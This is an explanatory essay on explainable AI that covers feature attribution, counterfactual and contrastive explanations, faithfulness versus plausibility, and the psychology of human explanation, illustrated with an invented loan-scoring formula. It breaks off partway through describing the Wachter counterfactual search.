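# What explanations of machine-learning decisions should provide, and why they must not deceive

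## What is an explanation of a machine-learning decision?

An explanation of a machine-learning decision is an account of why a computer system that learned its behaviour from data gave a particular output for a particular input, such as why it refused a loan application or flagged a scan. Researchers who develop methods for producing such accounts call their field explainable artificial intelligence, or XAI. The name is fairly recent, but *Beware of "Explanations" of AI* (Martens, Shmueli and colleagues, 2025) traces the work back to MYCIN, a medical system of the 1970s with a substantial explanation component. MYCIN applied rules that people had written, so an account of its output could list the rules it had applied. A system that has learned from data usually has no such list, which is the main reason its decisions are hard to explain.

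### Models, features and decisions

In machine learning, a training procedure, rather than a programmer, finds the rule that turns inputs into outputs. It adjusts a set of numbers, called parameters, until the outputs fit a large collection of examples, such as past loans labelled with whether the borrower repaid. The result is a trained model. The pieces of information it takes as input are called features, such as an applicant's income or the colour values of the pixels in a photograph. This literature uses "decision" broadly. *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (Miller, 2017) uses it for any output of an AI system, including a category or a choice of action.

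Suppose a bank scores loan applicants with this formula:

score = 0.5 × income − 0.8 × debt + 2 × years in current job

Money is in thousands of euros, and the bank approves anyone who scores 20 or more. An applicant with an income of 40, a debt of 10 and 2 years in the job scores 20 − 8 + 4 = 16, so the bank refuses. The example is invented, and a real credit model would be harder to read, but here anyone can check a proposed explanation of the refusal against the formula. Even in this simple example, the decision depends on both the formula, which gives the score, and a separate rule, which sets the threshold at 20. Martens and colleagues note that working systems usually surround their models with business rules and blacklists, so a refusal may be due as much to one of those as to anything the model learned.

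*Explaining Explanations* (Gilpin, Bau and colleagues, 2018) reports that ResNet, a widely used image classifier, has about 50 million learned parameters and uses about ten billion arithmetic operations to classify one picture. The owner can print every number, but a person who followed the arithmetic at one operation a second would need more than 300 years per picture. Even then, they would understand little, because the effect of a single parameter depends on the values of a great many others. No parameter can be read on its own the way 0.8 in the loan formula can be read as the penalty for each thousand euros of debt. Mittelstadt, Russell and Wachter (2019), in *Explaining Explanations in AI*, accept that functions of this kind may well be too complex for humans to comprehend.

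### Readable models and post-hoc explanations

One solution is to use only models that people can read. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, write that "the best explanation of a simple model is the model itself," and this is true of the loan formula. But Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, point out that even a simple type of model, a weighted sum, becomes incomprehensible once hundreds or thousands of features contribute to it, even if people can inspect each weight. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, add that calling a model "inherently interpretable" is a claim that needs evidence. Their example is attention, a mechanism in language-processing networks that gives different words different weights. Some researchers thought these weights directly showed the network's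 reasoning, but later experiments cast doubt on this.

The alternative is to leave the complex model unchanged and explain its decision afterwards, using a separate method or text. This is called a post-hoc explanation. Many post-hoc methods need only the model's inputs and outputs, so they work on almost any model, including one that a bank or hospital already uses. Martens and colleagues find it ironic that the remedy for one opaque algorithm is a second complicated one. Nothing guarantees that the second algorithm's explanation is true of the first.

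Explanations also differ in scope. A global explanation covers a model's overall behaviour, while a local explanation covers one decision. The loan formula is its own global explanation, and it shows that debt always lowers the score. But debt doesn't affect the score of an applicant who owes nothing, however large its weight. Ribeiro and colleagues note that features which matter globally may not matter locally, and vice versa. A rejected applicant mostly wants a local explanation. However, Mittelstadt and colleagues warn that a local explanation is no evidence that the model is trustworthy overall, since it describes only the small part of the model's behaviour relevant to that decision.

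### Feature attribution and counterfactual explanation

Feature attribution gives each feature a number for its influence on the output. LIME, the method of Ribeiro and colleagues, makes many altered copies of the input, for instance by deleting words from a text or greying out patches of a photograph, and records the model's output for each. It then fits a short weighted sum that approximates those outputs, with the copies nearest the original counting most. The weights in that sum are the explanation. In one example from Ribeiro and colleagues, a model predicts that a patient has flu, and LIME lists sneezing and headache as evidence for the prediction and the absence of fatigue as evidence against it.

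Ribeiro and colleagues also tried LIME on a deliberately flawed classifier. They trained it to tell wolves from huskies on 20 photographs in which every wolf had snow behind it and no husky did, so it in effect learned to detect snow. They showed its predictions to 27 graduate students who had taken a course in machine learning. After the students saw LIME's explanations, the number who trusted the classifier fell from 10 to 3, and the number who mentioned snow as a possible cue rose from 12 to 25. The sample was small and the flaw obvious, but the case shows that the purpose of an attribution is to help people see what a classifier relies on and decide whether to trust it.

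SHAP, the method of Lundberg and Lee, takes its numbers from a formula in game theory for sharing out a joint result among the players who produced it. The numbers add up exactly, leading from the model's average output to the output in question. For a weighted sum whose features vary independently of one another, the calculation is short:

attribution = weight × (this applicant's value − the average value)

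Suppose that the bank's average applicant earns 50, owes 15 and has been 5 years in the job, which gives an average score of 23. The refused applicant's attributions are then −5 for income, +4 for debt and −6 for years in the job, and 23 − 5 + 4 − 6 = 16. Debt counts in the applicant's favour, although the formula subtracts it, because this applicant owes less than average. A reader who doesn't know the baseline could easily conclude from the +4 that the bank rewards borrowing. In more complicated models, the effect of a feature depends on which others the calculation has already included, so SHAP averages over all possible orders of including them. Exact values are then hard to compute, so in practice people approximate them.

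A counterfactual explanation states how the input would have had to differ for the model to give another output. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, proposed it for people subject to automated decisions. In their example, an applicant learns that the lender refused the loan because income was £30,000, and that an income of £45,000 would have secured it. For the invented applicant, an income of 48 with everything else unchanged gives 24 − 8 + 4 = 20, and the bank approves. Much of the appeal is that the applicant learns how the decision depended on facts about them, in a form they can use, without having to see the formula. The counterfactual describes only the model, so it doesn't imply that people who earn 48 are more likely to repay. There are usually many true counterfactuals for one decision, and finding a good one in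 a model that nobody can solve by hand is a separate problem.

### Explanation and justification

Martens and colleagues separate two questions that a refused applicant might confuse: "why did the system deny me credit" and "why am I not credit-worthy". An answer to the first must accurately describe the system. The second concerns the applicant's own circumstances and prospects of repaying, which a model can predict well from proxies without representing any of their causes.

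An explanation also differs from a justification. On the definition that Miller adopts, a justification shows why a decision is good and need not describe how the system reached it. Suppose a loan officer defends the refusal by saying that the applicant's employer is about to close. That may be true, and an excellent reason not to lend, but it did not affect the score of 16, because the formula has no term for the employer's prospects.

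Some systems produce justifications by design. In *Generating Visual Explanations*, Hendricks, Akata and colleagues (2016) built one for a classifier of bird species. They observe that an account of the classifier's workings would read something like "This is a Western Grebe because filter 2 has a high activation", which would not help a birdwatcher. So they trained a sentence generator to write that the bird is a Western grebe because it has a long white neck, a pointy yellow beak and a red eye. The generator receives the image and the predicted species, and it learned from people's descriptions of bird photographs. Training rewarded sentences for fitting the picture and identifying the species, but not for matching the classifier's computation. A sentence about the red eye can therefore be correct about the bird even if the eye made no difference to the classification. Hendricks and colleagues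 openly call theirs a justification system, but a user who sees only the generated sentence cannot tell whether it describes how the classifier decided.

### Faithfulness and plausibility

Faithfulness is how accurately an explanation describes what produced the output. Plausibility is how convincing the explanation seems to people. Jacovi and Goldberg, who did much to separate the two terms, complain that many researchers treat evidence for one as evidence for the other. *Benchmarking Faithfulness* (2023) quotes a definition by Camburu under which a sound argument for the right answer is no sign of faithfulness, because such an argument exists regardless of how the model decided.

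An explanation can improve users' decisions without describing how the model reached its answer. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a text classifier paired with a system that highlights the words supposedly responsible for each answer. The system actually highlights random content words when the answer is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users soon distrust the answers with highlighted punctuation, while the highlighted words look sensible enough to them. Their decisions improve, so the explanations pass the usual test of a decision aid.

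That example is deliberately extreme. Because the sham explanation helps its users, one could defend it as long as nobody relies on what it claims. In Jacovi and Goldberg's second case, a judge sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, together with an explanation, and relies on the explanation as an account of the model's reasoning. They suggest that a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst outcome in this case.

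They also argue against treating faithfulness as all or nothing. Any explanation simpler than the model loses information, so a determined critic can always find inputs on which the two differ. It is more useful to ask whether an explanation is faithful enough for a given model and range of inputs. One rough measure is fidelity, the share of cases in which a simplified explanation predicts the same output as the model. Fidelity is imperfect because the explanation can reach the same outputs on different grounds. If older applicants at the invented bank had nearly always been longer in their jobs, an explanation that used age instead of years in the job could reproduce most of the bank's refusals, even though the bank's formula doesn't include age.

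### Interpretability and completeness

Gilpin and colleagues judge explanations by two other qualities, interpretability and completeness. An explanation is interpretable to the extent that a person can understand it, which requires simple descriptions in a vocabulary that means something to that person. It is complete to the extent that it describes the system accurately, and a more complete explanation lets someone anticipate the system's behaviour in more situations. A neural network can always be described with perfect completeness by listing all its parameters and operations. For ResNet, that means listing the ten billion steps it performs per picture, and hardly anyone would call the result an explanation.

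The loan formula is a rare case in which one line is both complete and interpretable. The shorter explanation "the bank refused because the applicant earns only 40" is easier to understand, but it misleads about other cases because it suggests that the bank would refuse everyone on 40. An applicant with the same income and the same two years in the job but no debt scores 24 and gets the loan. The shorter explanation only leaves things out. Martens and colleagues illustrate a different fault, in which an explanation makes something up by citing "employment stability" to a credit applicant although the model does not use it.

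Mittelstadt and colleagues compare simplified explanations to Newtonian physics, which works well for everyday engineering but fails at very large and very small scales. A simplification does little harm to people who know where it fails, but lay recipients of an explanation usually don't. Gilpin and colleagues therefore want systems to offer more detailed descriptions alongside the simple ones, and researchers to assess a method across the whole range, from its simplest descriptions to its most detailed. They are wary of judging methods by people's ratings alone, because raters favour simple descriptions, and a method designed to please them may produce explanations that are persuasive instead of transparent. Whether such explanations deceive the recipient is both an ethical and a technical question.

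People don't ask each other for complete explanations either. On Miller's reading of the research, they expect one or two causes, chosen by comparing what happened with some alternative and suited to the listener.

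## How do people explain things to one another, and what follows for machines?

Miller drew this account from a survey of more than 250 publications in philosophy, psychology and cognitive science. He released the survey as a preprint in 2017 and published it in the journal *Artificial Intelligence* in 2019. He complained that most researchers in explainable AI relied on their own intuition about what makes an explanation good. He thought they were badly placed to judge because their expertise makes them very different from the people who need the explanations.

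Miller, Howe and Sonenberg (2017), in *Explainable AI*, made the same complaint, borrowing a phrase from the software designer Alan Cooper, who blamed bad software on "inmates running the asylum", meaning programmers who design for themselves. They went through 23 articles that researchers had suggested for a workshop on explainable AI, set one aside because it was itself a survey of the psychology, and judged 17 of the others to be on topic. Of those 17, eleven cited no research on how people explain, only one based its method on such research, and four reported tests on people. The sample is tiny, and they call it merely illustrative. Mittelstadt and colleagues later overstated the result, citing the survey as having found no use of social science at all. The LIME paper by Ribeiro and colleagues was among the articles that cited no psychology, but Miller, Howe and Sonenberg praise it for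 reporting several tests of its explanations on people. So researchers who don't draw on psychology can still find out what people make of an explanation by running experiments.

The review has four main findings. People ask why one thing happened rather than another. They answer with one or two of many causes, and their choice follows regular biases. They find causes more satisfying than probabilities. And they fit the answer to what they think the listener already knows, as they do in other conversations.

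### The spider and the beetle

Miller illustrates the findings with an imaginary program that sorts pictures of arthropods, the group of animals that includes insects and spiders. It knows four types:

| Type | Legs | Stinger | Eyes | Compound eyes | Wings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spider | 8 | no | 8 | no | 0 |
| Beetle | 6 | no | 2 | yes | 2 |
| Bee | 6 | yes | 5 | yes | 4 |
| Fly | 6 | no | 5 | yes | 2 |

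In the dialogue he invents, a user asks why the program labelled a picture as a spider instead of a beetle. The program answers that the animal has eight legs, like a spider, while beetles have six. The user asks where the number eight came from, and the program highlights the legs it counted. The user then asks how it knows that spiders have eight legs, and it answers that almost every eight-legged animal in its training data was labelled "spider". Finally, the user objects that an octopus can have eight legs too, and the program replies that its function is only to classify arthropods. These questions are about different parts of the system (the classification, the counting, the training and the purpose), so a good answer to one would not answer another.

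The first answer is also much shorter than it could have been. According to the table, a spider differs from a beetle in its number of legs and eyes, and in having no compound eyes or wings. Comparing the two rules out only the stinger, which neither has, so the legs must have been chosen on some other basis. If the user had asked why the program labelled a picture as a fly instead of a beetle, the comparison would have been enough, because the only difference in the table is that flies have five eyes and beetles two. Mentioning the fly's six legs would be useless, even though the program counted them, because beetles also have six.

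### Why people ask "rather than"

In Miller's terms, the fact is the outcome that occurred, and the foil is the alternative outcome the questioner compares it with, such as an approved loan. A counterfactual explanation instead describes an alternative input, such as an income of 48. Miller also calls the person or system that explains the explainer, and the person who receives the explanation the explainee.

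The philosophical case for contrastive explanation starts from ambiguous questions. Gijsbers (2018), in *Reconciling Contrastive and Non-contrastive Explanation*, retells an example from Alan Garfinkel. A priest asked the bank robber Willie Sutton why he robbed banks, and Sutton replied that banks were where the money was. This explains why he robbed banks rather than other places, but the priest wanted to know why he robbed banks rather than living honestly. Bas van Fraassen's example is "Why did Adam eat the apple?", which might mean "rather than throwing it away", "rather than some other fruit" or "rather than Satan eating it". Adam's hunger answers the first version but not the second. Garfinkel and van Fraassen concluded that every request for an explanation has a foil, the alternative it contrasts with, even when nobody states it. The psychologist Denis Hilton similarly holds that in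 everyday life people explain why a puzzling event happened in one case and not in a comparison case.

In *Making a Difference*, the philosopher Peter Lipton shows how citing the same cause can satisfy one person but not another. During a famine in India, a peasant may blame the drought, while an official of the World Health Organization blames the government for not storing enough food. They agree about what happened, but the peasant is comparing this year with other years, and the official is comparing India with other countries.

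Miller adopts Lipton's rule for a correct answer, the Difference Condition. To explain why P happened rather than Q, one must cite a cause of P that has no counterpart in the history that led to Q not happening. Suppose Smith develops paresis, a late complication of syphilis, and Jones does not. Smith's syphilis explains why he, rather than Jones, developed paresis, as long as Jones never had syphilis. If Jones had it too, it does not explain this difference, although it is still a cause of Smith's paresis.

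Lipton arrived at this rule after considering two others that fail on the same case. The first is to explain why Smith fell ill and then say that this ruled out the foil, but Smith's illness did not protect Jones. The second comes from the philosopher David Lewis, whose *Causal Explanation* holds that to explain an event is to give some information about its causal history. For a contrast, Lewis asks for a cause of the fact that would not have been a cause of the foil if the foil had happened. When both men have syphilis, Smith's infection passes this test because it would not have caused Jones's paresis, yet it doesn't explain why Smith rather than Jones developed paresis.

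Under the bank's formula, the explanation for a refusal depends on the foil. If the foil is an applicant with the same income and time in the job but no debt, who gets the loan, debt is the whole difference. If the foil is the bank's average applicant, who would also get the loan, debt can't explain the contrast, because the average applicant owes more. The refused applicant's low income and short time in the job explain it. Both answers are true of the formula. Lipton leaves open what an explanation should include when, as in the second case, there are several differences and some of them favor the opposite outcome.

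### Can one do without the foil?

Mittelstadt and colleagues report that the philosopher David-Hillel Ruben isn't convinced that all causal explanations are contrastive, and thinks traditional theories could account for them even if they were. On his analysis, which Gijsbers sets out, "P rather than Q" means that P happened and that its happening prevented Q. Each of these two facts can then have an ordinary explanation without a foil. Ruben considers "why P rather than not P?" a long-winded way of asking "why P?".

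Lipton has a good reply. He went to see the play *Jumpers* on a night when *Candide* was also on, and he prefers contemporary plays. His preference explains why he saw *Jumpers* rather than *Candide*, but not why he saw *Jumpers*, because it doesn't explain why he went out at all. Under Ruben's analysis this would be impossible, because explaining the contrast would include explaining the plain fact. Gijsbers adds the case of a man who is stabbing his own hand and explains that putting it in a fire would hurt more. This explains why he chose the knife over the fire, but not why he is stabbing himself.

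Ruben's side can still take a weaker position. Christopher Hitchcock proposed treating it as given that one of the two alternatives happened, so that the preference only has to explain why Lipton saw *Jumpers*, given that he saw one of the two plays. Gijsbers thinks this leaves little to argue about, because a contrastive explanation is a fragment of a complete one. A complete explanation would have to cite everything that made a difference to the event, which means its entire causal history. Nobody gives such an explanation, so in practice every explanation is a fragment.

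That seems right, so designers needn't wait for the philosophers to agree. Lipton's useful point, that a contrast can be easier to explain than the plain fact, holds on either view. But a model differs from a famine in that its computation has a complete description, which for the loan formula takes one line. Contrast is a convenience when explaining a model that small, but a person can hardly do without it when the model is a network that performs ten billion operations for each picture.

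People who ask for explanations rarely state their foil. Other people mostly work it out without noticing, but this is difficult for a machine. Miller suggests using the normal case as the foil. Miller also considers treating "why X?" as "why X rather than not X?", but Lipton had already shown that this amounts to asking for all the causes. Using the normal case, a system that assesses the risk of glaucoma, an eye disease, could compare a patient who has a positive diagnosis with typical patients who don't. But somebody has to decide what is typical, and the two loan comparisons show that this decision can change which causes the explanation includes.

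Jeroen Van Bouwel and Erik Weber, whose classification Miller reports, distinguish three sorts of contrast. A refused applicant might ask why the bank refused the loan rather than approved it, why it refused them and approved another applicant, or why it refused this year after approving last year. Van Bouwel and Weber also recognise plain questions, which may have no foil. People ask these out of curiosity about how something came about, and the answer needs to be an unbroken causal story. Someone who wants to know how a credit model works in general might be asking a plain question.

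### How people choose a cause

Even when people ask why one thing happened rather than another, there are usually too many causes to list. Hilton mapped the causal chain in a few-paragraph story about a fatal car accident and found more than 20 events and 30 causes. People asked to explain the accident would mention only a few of them.

People choose which cause to cite partly by how abnormal it is. Cheng and Novick (1991) point out that no investigator would say that gravity caused a plane crash, although the plane couldn't have crashed without it. Investigators look for a broken component, a pilot's error or wind shear, and treat gravity as a condition that enabled the crash. People say that the space shuttle Challenger exploded in 1986 because of faulty seals, and don't mention the oxygen in the atmosphere, which is there at every launch. Hilton and Ben Slugoski took such cases to show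 that people pick the condition that is unusual against the background they share with the listener. The exact rule is in dispute, and Cheng and Novick ran two experiments to test their own model against accounts based on normality and on conversation.

The accident whose causes Hilton counted comes from an experiment by Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, described in Miller's review. Mr Jones drives through a yellow light and is killed when a truck driven by a teenager on drugs hits his car. In one version of the story, he has taken an unusual route home to enjoy the view along the beach. In the other, he has taken his normal route but left work early. Kahneman and Tversky asked participants to imagine being members of his family and to complete a sentence beginning "if only". Participants tended to undo whichever the story had made unusual, the route or the departure time. When asked to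 take the side of the teenager's family instead, people more often undid something the teenager had done. Which cause they thought mattered therefore depended on their sympathies, and not just on which event was least probable.

Control matters as well, and in one experiment it mattered more than abnormality. Vittorio Girotto and colleagues told participants about a Mr Bianchi, who came home late from work and found his wife dying. He had been delayed by a stop at a bar for a drink and by three events outside his control, such as abnormal traffic. Participants overwhelmingly chose to undo the stop at the bar, wherever the researchers placed it in the sequence and whether or not it was unusual for him. In another experiment, participants were less inclined to undo a delay that circumstances had forced on him, such as stopping because of an asthma attack. Rachel McCloy and Ruth Byrne gave people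 a similar story in which the man had chosen all his delays, and found that people named the less appropriate ones as causes. They saw stopping for a burger as more of a cause than stopping to visit his parents.

People also tend to prefer explanations that involve intentional actions. Hilton and colleagues described an accident on an icy road and varied how the ice had formed. Participants rated the explanation best when someone had deliberately sprayed water on the road, next best when someone had spilled it by accident, and worst when it came from a storm. People will also trace a death by poisoning to the person who put the poison in the victim's food, rather than stopping at the poison itself.

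Other criteria are closer to logic. Lipton argues that people prefer a necessary cause. Suppose beetles grow long wings at certain temperatures if they carry either of two mutations. Even if we know which mutation a beetle carries, the temperature is the better explanation of its long wings, because it could have grown them with the other mutation but not at another temperature. James Woodward argues that people also like a cause that is sufficient alone, so a third mutation that lengthened the wings at any temperature would be a better explanation than either of the first two. Several authors add robustness, meaning that the cause would still have produced the effect if other circumstances had been somewhat different.

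Hana Chockler and Joseph Halpern turned necessity into a matter of degree, which they call responsibility:

responsibility of a cause = 1 / (N + 1)

A cause's responsibility is 1/(N + 1), where N is the smallest number of other things that would have to change before the outcome depended on that cause alone. Suppose three loan officers decide by majority, and all three vote to refuse. No single vote decides the outcome, but each would if one of the other officers had voted to approve, so N is 1 and each officer's responsibility is 1/2. If the vote had been two to one, each of the two who refused would have had full responsibility, because either could have reversed the result. Tobias Gerstenberg and David Lagnado tested the measure with teams of players who had to count triangles in a picture, and it predicted how the players divided responsibility better than two simpler models did.

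Finally, people leave out what the listener already knows. Slugoski and colleagues gave participants a police report about a boy named George, who had assaulted someone at school, and asked them to explain the assault to another person. Some participants believed this person already knew about George's character, and others believed the person already knew about the circumstances of the fight. Participants cited whichever kind of cause they thought the listener didn't know about.

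### How people judge the answer

Paul Thagard's theory of explanatory coherence predicts that people accept an explanation more readily if it agrees with what they already believe, and that they prefer explanations that cite fewer causes and account for more events. Stephen Read and Amy Marcus-Newhall tested the last two predictions with a story about a woman named Cheryl, who had gained weight, felt tired and suffered from nausea. She could have stopped exercising, caught mononucleosis and picked up a stomach virus, or she could be pregnant. Participants preferred pregnancy, the single cause that explained all three symptoms.

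The pregnancy is also more likely than three separate misfortunes, so the participants may simply have been good at probability. Tania Lombrozo designed an experiment to separate a preference for simplicity from a judgment of probability. She described a patient whose symptoms could come from one disease or from several, and she told some participants how common each disease was, choosing the numbers so that the combination was more likely than the single disease. People who weren't given the numbers chose the single disease. Giving the numbers weakened this preference but did not remove it, and people chose the combination only when it was a good deal more likely. The preference weakened further when she stated the combined probability outright. So some of the preference comes from poor arithmetic, but some of it looks like a real liking for simpler explanations, strong enough to lead people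 to the wrong answer.

Probabilities also make poor explanations. In an example of Miller's, a student asks why she got only 50% in an exam, and the teacher tells her that most students got around 50%. This is true but doesn't help her. Explaining why most students did poorly would be better, and explaining what went wrong in her own paper would be better still. An attribution method that reports "applicants like you are usually refused" would fail in the same way.

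Hilton argues, and Miller agrees, that a good explanation must be true or likely, but that the truest or most likely cause is often not the best explanation. We are more certain that there was oxygen around the Challenger than we are about the seals, yet the seals are the better explanation. This argument is convincing as far as it goes, but Miller says in a footnote that a fact meets the truth condition if it is true or merely seems likely, so a plausible falsehood would meet it.

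### Should machines do the same?

Miller claims only that, if the explanations are for people, models of how people explain are "a good way to start". He adds that people attribute human traits to artificial agents and will therefore expect them to explain themselves as a person would, and that a full list of causes is more than most people can take in. These are good reasons to expect human-like explanations to be easy to follow, but not to expect them to be accurate, and several of the experiments above demonstrate bias.

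The refused loan shows how an explanation can mislead even when every candidate is true. A program that looked for abnormal causes would cite the applicant's income or time in the job, both of which are below average. A program that looked for causes under the applicant's control would cite the debt, because paying off half of it would bring the score to exactly 20. That advice is useful, but it may leave the applicant thinking that the bank considered them a heavy borrower, when their debt was smaller than average. Miller suggests that designers could give priority to features that record intentional acts, even in a system that has no goals of its own, because the explanations would be more intuitive. But a credit model might give the same weight to a payment the applicant chose to skip and to a redundancy. If its explanations always mentioned the skipped payment because people like to blame,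 they would wrongly suggest that the model was judging the applicant's conduct.

Miller writes that if an explanation is meant to generate trust, persuading people that a decision is right could sometimes matter more than conveying its true cause. He suggests that a less likely explanation may be better if it is more convincing and we want people to act in some positive way. Later he says that when trust is the goal, simplicity, generality and coherence should be considered alongside likelihood "or even above" it.

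This is the weakest part of the review. People who explain an accident usually have to guess at its causes, so a less likely explanation might still be the right one. But Miller notes elsewhere in the review that a system explaining its own decision doesn't have to guess, because it can identify the causes with certainty. If so, a "less likely" explanation is one that the system's own records show to be false. In practice, post-hoc methods often leave it uncertain what the model did, but that hardly justifies choosing the explanation that sounds best. The review also endorses the philosopher Paul Grice's conversational rules, the first of which forbids saying what one believes to be false, but Miller never explains how that rule fits with his advice on trust.

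Miller also raises a practical objection. David Dodd and Jeffrey Bradshaw gave people an account of a car accident that came either from one of the drivers or from a bystander. People trusted the bystander more, and they remembered the bystander's false assumptions as facts, even when they had seen the correct facts beforehand. They did not do this with the driver's assumptions. Miller infers that people who know a system's explanations are meant to win their trust may discount them as biased. The experiment is just as worrying for a system that people think is neutral, because they would remember its mistakes as true.

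Mittelstadt and colleagues largely accept that machines should explain things as people do. They want machine explanations to be contrastive, selective and social, with relevance depending on the recipient's interests as well as each feature's statistical weight. But they see that selecting what to explain gives the explainer power. A lender may want to be trusted while the applicant wants to understand the refusal, and a malicious lender could choose the explanation least likely to be challenged. It might, for instance, cite a postcode or "leadership" when these stand in for a legally protected characteristic. The paper's remedy is to let the recipient dispute whether the decision was justified. This helps people who already suspect something is wrong, but it's less clear how it helps those whom the explanation has satisfied.

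It is also uncertain how far these findings apply to machines. Most participants in these experiments were judging accidents, illnesses and one another, and one of the few studies in Miller's review that involved a machine does not fit well with the idea that people want only one or two causes. Todd Kulesza and colleagues gave people song recommendations with explanations that varied in how correct they were and how many of the underlying causes they covered. People understood the recommender best when the explanations were both correct and complete, though these took more effort. They liked correct but incomplete explanations least and asked for clarification most often when given them. Complete but partly incorrect explanations helped people understand more than correct but incomplete ones did, but led to lower trust.

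The step is easiest to defend in a narrower form, which Miller also offers. If the aim is to report the most likely causes, then simplicity, generality and coherence can decide which of them to mention first. Human preferences then rank only causes that have already passed a test of truth, so a false explanation can't be chosen for its appeal. A selection of true causes can still mislead, as the debt example shows, so a designer would need to find out what people conclude from the explanation. Miller and colleagues ask for experiments to test this even when a method follows the psychology closely, though they accept cheaper substitutes in early work.

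## How is a contrastive explanation computed, and does it help people?

A person can apply Lipton's Difference Condition by judgement, but a program needs an exact definition. Miller (2018) gave one in *Contrastive Explanation*, using equations to state which changes would have altered an outcome. Wachter and colleagues used a more practical method, in which a computer searches for an input close to the original that produces the desired output. Experiments testing whether contrastive and counterfactual explanations help people have had mixed results.

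### Two contrastive questions

A refused applicant may ask "why did the bank refuse me rather than approve me?", where the approval is hypothetical, or "why did the bank refuse me but approve my neighbour?", where both outcomes occurred. Miller reserves the word "foil" for the hypothetical alternative and calls the outcome in the other case the "surrogate", a term he takes from the philosopher Petri Ylikoski. He first named the two questions "alternative" and "congruent", then renamed them "counterfactual" and "bi-factual" in a later version of *Contrastive Explanation*.

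A bi-factual question can also compare one application under two versions of a model. Someone who asks why the bank approved them last year but refused them this year, on identical figures, is asking what changed in the model. People can also ask why two different cases got the same outcome. Miller complains in the later version that researchers have neglected bi-factual questions. He cites a study of diagnostic software in intensive care, in which some clinicians wanted to see past patients with similar symptoms but not necessarily the same diagnosis.

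### The definitions

Miller's definitions use structural models. In a structural model M, some variables get their values from outside and equations determine the others. For the invented bank, the variables are income, debt, years in the job, the score and the decision, and the equations are the loan formula and the rule that the bank approves any score of 20 or more. A context u fixes the outside values, which here are the applicant's circumstances. The expression (M, u) ⊨ φ means that φ is true in M in context u, and [X ← x] means that the variable X is forced to equal x while every other equation stays the same.

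The equations need only describe the program, not the world. For example, in a program that sorts animals by their legs, the number of legs causes the output, even though genes are what make an animal a spider.

Miller starts from Halpern's definition of an actual cause. The values X = x are an actual cause of φ in (M, u) if they meet three conditions:

1. X = x and φ are both true in (M, u).
2. Some other values x′ would have made φ false, if necessary with certain other variables W held at their actual values w: (M, u) ⊨ [X ← x′, W ← w] ¬φ.
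3. No smaller part of X = x meets the first two conditions.

The applicant's income of 40 is an actual cause of the refusal, because the bank would have approved the application if the income had been 48. The debt of 10 and the 2 years in the job are also actual causes, because changing either the debt to 5 or the time in the job to 4 years would bring the score to exactly 20.

For "why φ rather than ψ?", the answer is a pair ⟨X = x, X = y⟩, which gives the actual values and the values that the foil would have needed. A partial cause is any part of an actual cause, including the whole of it. The pair is a contrastive cause if:

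1. X = x is a partial cause of the fact φ in (M, u).
2. The foil ψ is false in (M, u).
3. In some hypothetical variant of the situation, which one reaches by setting some variables W to values w, X = y is a partial cause of ψ.
4. x and y differ for every variable in X.
5. No larger set of variables meets conditions 1 to 4.

The fourth condition comes from Lipton. In Miller's table of arthropods, a bee and a fly have the same numbers of legs and eyes, so the answer to "why a bee rather than a fly?" includes only the stinger and the four wings. Someone who knew only that the animal had four wings could answer that question well, although they couldn't explain why the program chose "bee" from all the possible labels. If the foil is impossible in the model, the third condition fails and there is no contrastive cause. Miller thinks this is right, because the person should learn that the alternative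 was never available.

For the refused loan, the definition allows at least three answers: ⟨income = 40, income = 48⟩, ⟨debt = 10, debt = 5⟩ and ⟨years = 2, years = 4⟩. An income of 60 in place of 48 would also qualify, because no condition requires the nearest value that would work. A designer therefore needs something besides the definition, which helps to recognise an answer, to choose between answers.

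The bi-factual version is simpler because it needs no hypothetical situation. X = x must be a partial cause of φ in the first case, X = y must be a partial cause of ψ in the second, and the last two conditions stay the same. Suppose the approved neighbour also earns 40 and owes 10 but has held the job for 4 years, for a score of 20 − 8 + 8 = 20. Income and debt are causes in both cases, but their values are the same, so the explanation can cite only years in the job. When the two cases involve different models, the explanation can also cite equations. If the bank had approved scores of 15 or more last year, an applicant who scored 16 both times would learn that the threshold had changed.

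### What the explainee already knows

A contrastive cause doesn't explain anything to someone who already knew it, and people habitually leave out what the listener knows. Halpern and Pearl (2005) formalize this in *Causes and Explanations* by defining an explanation as a fact that the person doesn't know for certain but that would, if true, be an actual cause. They represent the person's knowledge as K, the set of contexts the person considers possible. Miller adapts this definition to pairs. The person must accept that φ happened and ψ didn't, and must be unsure beforehand about both halves of the pair. The pair must also be a contrastive cause in every context in K where its first half is true, and contain nothing superfluous.

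However, this definition fits the refused applicant badly because it assumes that the person receiving the explanation knows the equations and is unsure about the inputs. Applicants know what they earn but have never seen the equations. Miller also gives a more general definition for people who are unsure about the model itself.

McAreavey and Liu (2023), in *Modifications of the Miller definition of contrastive (counterfactual) explanations*, found a more technical fault, which Miller's definition inherits from Halpern and Pearl's. In one example, either lightning or a dropped match is enough to start a forest fire, and the explainee at first considers every combination possible, including neither. The original definition then gives no explanation of the fire, although "lightning" and "a match" are both natural ones. In a second example, the match works only if someone has also spilled benzine,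 and the explainee already knows that lightning struck. The definition then gives answers with irrelevant additions, such as "lightning, and nobody dropped a match". McAreavey and Liu repair the contrastive version by building it on two later definitions of explanation, one by Halpern and one by Borner. The fault is not a strong argument against Miller's approach, because the repair leaves the idea of paired causes intact.

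### Searching for the nearest approved applicant

Wachter and colleagues avoid defining causes. They look for an input x′ that is close to the original input x and gets the desired output, by solving this problem:

minimise over x′, maximise over λ: λ × (f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′)

Here f is the trained model, which stays fixed, and y′ is the desired output. The squared term penalizes outputs that differ from y′, and λ sets the weight of that penalty. The last term, d, is the distance between the two inputs. Training a model uses much the same mathematics, but it keeps the examples fixed and adjusts the model's parameters. Ordinary training software can therefore carry out the search.

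In practice, the software solves for x′ repeatedly, raising λ each time, until the output is close enough to the target. For the refused applicant, the target is a score of 20. With λ at 0.01 and the distance defined below, the best solution changes nothing, despite the penalty for missing the target. With λ at 1, the best solution is an income of 47.8, which scores 19.9, so the bank would still refuse. As λ grows further, the income approaches 48.

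The result depends heavily on the distance. Wachter and colleagues suggest dividing the change in each feature by that feature's typical spread, and adding up the results:

d(x, x′) = sum over features of |original value − new value| / spread

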